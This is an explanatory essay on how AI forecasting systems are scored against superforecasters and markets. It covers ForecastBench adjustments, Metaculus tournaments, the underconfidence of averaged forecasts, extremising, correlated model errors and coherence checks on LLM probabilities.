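Forecasters answer different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the scoring code, gives the rule for market questions:

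$$B = \text{mean}\big[(p-z)^2 - (m-z)^2\big] + C ,$$

where $p$ is the forecast, $z$ the outcome, $m$ the market price on the day the forecast is due, and $C$ the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions. The leaderboard then converts $B$ to a Brier Index, $(1-\sqrt{B}) \times 100\%$, on which constant forecasts of 50% score 50% without the adjustment.

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds say in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index is strictly proper because it preserves the ranking of Brier scores. A reader rightly questions this in a comment on their post. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration, as shown earlier. Over hundreds of questions, the average score varies little by chance, so the incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears.

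In March 2026, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.086 and the best models 0.103. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported several systems that were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI and used an ensemble of models. Dominus' figures for market questions in August show what these scores mean:

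| Forecast | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 76.6% | 0.055 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6% | 0.060 |
| Market price on the due date | 72.3% | 0.077 |
| Market price shown to forecasters, ten days older | 70.9% | 0.085 |
| The benchmark's own baseline models, shown the price | 68.1% | 0.102 |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5% | 0.235 |

The baseline models would have done better by copying the market price from their prompts. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as losing to the price the entries were shown, but the adjusted score uses a newer price, which makes the test somewhat harder. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying the price they were shown.

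The comparison with people has other weaknesses. The superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Because $C$ rose, their index fell from 80.3% in April to 75.6% in August even though their forecasts didn't change. In its reply, *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Forecasts that close to the prices add almost no evidence of their own. The choice of questions also limits how far the scores apply to real decisions. Alur and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, question the relevance of items such as chess players' ratings.

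### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros. It chooses the bots by their results on separate questions, which prevents lucky scores on the shared questions from deciding who is on the team. On yes-or-no questions each team's forecast is its median. If the event happens, the bots' head-to-head score is

$$100 \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}} .$$

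When the bots forecast 80% and the Pros 70%, the bots gain 13 points if the event happens and lose 41 if it doesn't. The earlier results come from Metaculus' review and *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the latest come from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 95% interval −21.8 to −0.7 |
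| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

A score of −20 means that the bots assigned the actual outcome a probability roughly 18% lower than the Pros did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% lower. In the summer, four individual Pros still ranked above every bot.

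The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest with hundreds of entrants. An AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Winning against so many entrants takes some luck as well as skill. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

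None of these overall scores measures calibration separately, so a team can match the Pros' score and still state probabilities that are systematically too high, too low or too cautious.

### Why averages are too cautious

Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each sees independent evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each moves from odds of 1:1 to 4:1 and says 80%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the ratios and reach 16:1, or 94%. Averaging the two forecasts still gives 80%, the same as if both forecasters had seen a single piece of evidence.

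Averaging still improves on a single forecaster. Suppose a forecaster whose evidence points the other way with the same strength says 20%. The two forecasters agree 68% of the time, and when they disagree, their average is 50%. The Brier score is 0.160 for either forecaster alone, 0.131 for the average and 0.118 for the correct combination.

Ranjan and Gneiting proved the general result in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010). A linear pool, which is a weighted average of probabilities, is never calibrated if its members are calibrated and sometimes disagree. For two forecasts $p_1$ and $p_2$ with weights $w$ and $1-w$, the proof is short. Calibration of each member means that $\mathbb{E}[p_i z] = \mathbb{E}[p_i^2]$. For the pool $\bar p = w p_1 + (1-w)p_2$, it follows that

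$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar p\,(z-\bar p)\big] = w(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p_1-p_2)^2\big] .$$

The left side would be zero if the pool were calibrated. The right side is zero only if the two forecasts always agree or one has no weight. Otherwise it is positive and the pool is underconfident, so outcomes tend to exceed its high forecasts and fall short of its low ones.

The right side is also the ensemble spread under the Brier score. In the example it is 0.029, the improvement from 0.160 to 0.131. So the disagreement that makes averaging useful also makes the average too cautious.

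The theorem assumes calibrated members, but language models are often overconfident, which can offset the underconfidence that averaging introduces. If both forecasters said 94% when each one's evidence justified only 80%, their average would be exactly right whenever they agreed. The same effect may partly explain why deep ensembles are well calibrated.

### Extremising

Extremising moves a pooled forecast $\bar p$ away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds, $\ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$, by a constant $a$. This is temperature scaling of the pool with $T = 1/a$. With $a = 2$, 80% becomes 94%, the correct answer in the example. But if the two forecasters had read the same article, 80% would already be right and $a$ should be 1, so the right constant depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Ranjan and Gneiting instead correct the pool by fitting a flexible curve, the cumulative beta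 distribution, to past forecasts and outcomes.

Extremising also needs the right centre. Suppose both forecasters start at 10% and see the same independent evidence as before. Each then says 31%, and the correct combination is 64%. Multiplying the log-odds by 2 gives 16%, which moves the forecast in the wrong direction. The forecast should move away from the starting point of 10%, not from 50%. Platt scaling can do this because it fits both a multiplier and a constant:

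$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = a\ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p} + b .$$

Here $a = 2$ and $b = \ln 9$ give 64%. Base rates matter in practice, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved to no.

Tests of Platt scaling on model forecasts have had mixed results. Metaculus found that it improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found that it made a GPT-5.1 forecaster's Brier score 1.7% worse on ForecastBench questions. The fitted multiplier can be below 1, which makes forecasts less extreme, so an improvement alone doesn't show that the original forecasts were too cautious. In a survey of winning bot makers, those who capped their bots' most extreme forecasts tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, but a cap makes sense under a log score, where one confident mistake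 can cancel many small gains.

### The limit from shared errors

Averaging reduces errors only if they differ between forecasters. If $n$ forecasts have errors with variance $s^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\big[n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2\big] = s^2\Big(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\Big) .$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $rs^2$ and not zero. The table gives the remaining share of the original variance.

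| Correlation | 2 forecasts | 5 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 44% | 37% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 76% | 73% | 70% |

At a correlation of 0.7, a thousand forecasts are worth less than two independent ones.

Repeated runs of one model share most of their error. Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of their forecaster, which lowered its Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.152 to about 0.142. If the runs differ only by random noise, averaging ten removes nine-tenths of the noise variance, so the full variance is about 0.011 and more runs could lower the score by only another 0.001. The remaining 0.141 comes from errors that every run makes and from the unpredictability of the events.

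Models from different developers also share errors. The largest measurement of this, by Kim, Garg and colleagues in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), covered more than 350 models answering ordinary test questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Agreement on wrong answers is not the $r$ in the formula, so it can't be used to calculate how many forecasters are worth averaging.

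Bots' forecasts can also agree because the bots use the same models and information. Of the ten best-placed bot makers who answered Metaculus' spring survey, nine used GPT-5.4. Bots may also draw on the same news and market prices. In the spring, a team of two bots did better than the top bot alone, but teams stopped improving well before ten members and declined beyond that. In the summer, the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Shared errors alone would make scores level off as teams grew. The decline probably comes from adding weaker bots, which the formula doesn't account for because it assumes that all bots are equally accurate.

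Averaging in a somewhat weaker forecaster can still help if its errors differ from those of the best forecaster. When its errors are 20% larger, the average of the two has 9% lower error variance than the best forecaster alone if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, but 15% higher if the correlation is 0.9. Nostreambot's developer added xAI's Grok to the open-source bot because Grok's errors had a low correlation with those of the other models.

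### Tests of coherence

Probabilities can be checked against one another before anyone knows the outcome. An event and its negation must have probabilities that add up to 1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a violation by the profit that a trader could make from it with certainty. If a model gives an event probability $f$ and its negation probability $g$, the profit in a market that pays by the log score is

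$$V = -2\ln\Big(\sqrt{f(1-g)} + \sqrt{(1-f)\,g}\Big) .$$

The profit is zero only if $f + g = 1$. If a model gives 60% for both, the profit is 0.041. If it gives 95% and 25%, the sum is still 120%, but the profit is 0.090, because the same 20-point excess is a larger contradiction near certainty.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the GPT-5.1 forecaster's probabilities were consistent with each other, using questions from May to July 2026. For every question they added its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of nested events, such as winning an election by at least 1% and by at least 5%. The model answered each question separately. Its probabilities for a question and its negation typically summed to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%, a squared error of 0.047. For the sets of alternatives, the sum was typically off by about 47 points,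 a squared error of 0.224.

Part of this incoherence is noise. Two separate answers, each with the noise variance of 0.011 estimated above, would give a squared error of 0.022 for negations even if the model were coherent on average. Averaging ten runs removed 42% of the violations for negations and alternatives combined, close to the reduction expected from this estimate. Much of the rest is systematic. A tendency to overestimate whatever event a question describes, like the lean towards yes in the Silicon Crowd study, would inflate the probabilities of both an event and its negation, and averaging more runs would not remove it.

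Making forecasts coherent does not necessarily make each one more accurate. Suppose the true probability of an event is 60% and a model gives 60% to both the event and its negation. The smallest adjustment that restores coherence changes both to 50%. The total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.02, but the forecast for the event itself gets worse. In Yuan and colleagues' test, this kind of adjustment removed every coherence violation and lowered the Brier score by 2.8%. Prompting a language model to reconcile the forecasts, without training it to do so, also removed every violation but raised the Brier score by 4.0%. A small model trained to reconcile them lowered the score by 9.3% and removed 83% to 90% of the violations. Without access to the forecaster's written reasoning, it lowered the score by only 2.7%.

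Conditional questions, such as how likely a recession is if a given party wins, may be even harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports secondhand that models did significantly worse on them in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier.

These results are evidence against treating a single stated probability as a report of a stored belief. The model searches and reasons afresh for each question, and another run or a negated question can produce a number inconsistent with the first. People also give incoherent probabilities, so incoherence doesn't prove that a model has no beliefs. The average over several runs and both phrasings is a better candidate for the model's opinion, since it removes much of the noise and any bias towards yes that affects both phrasings equally. But coherence doesn't show that the model knows anything about the question, since a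 model that always answered 50% would also pass the negation test.
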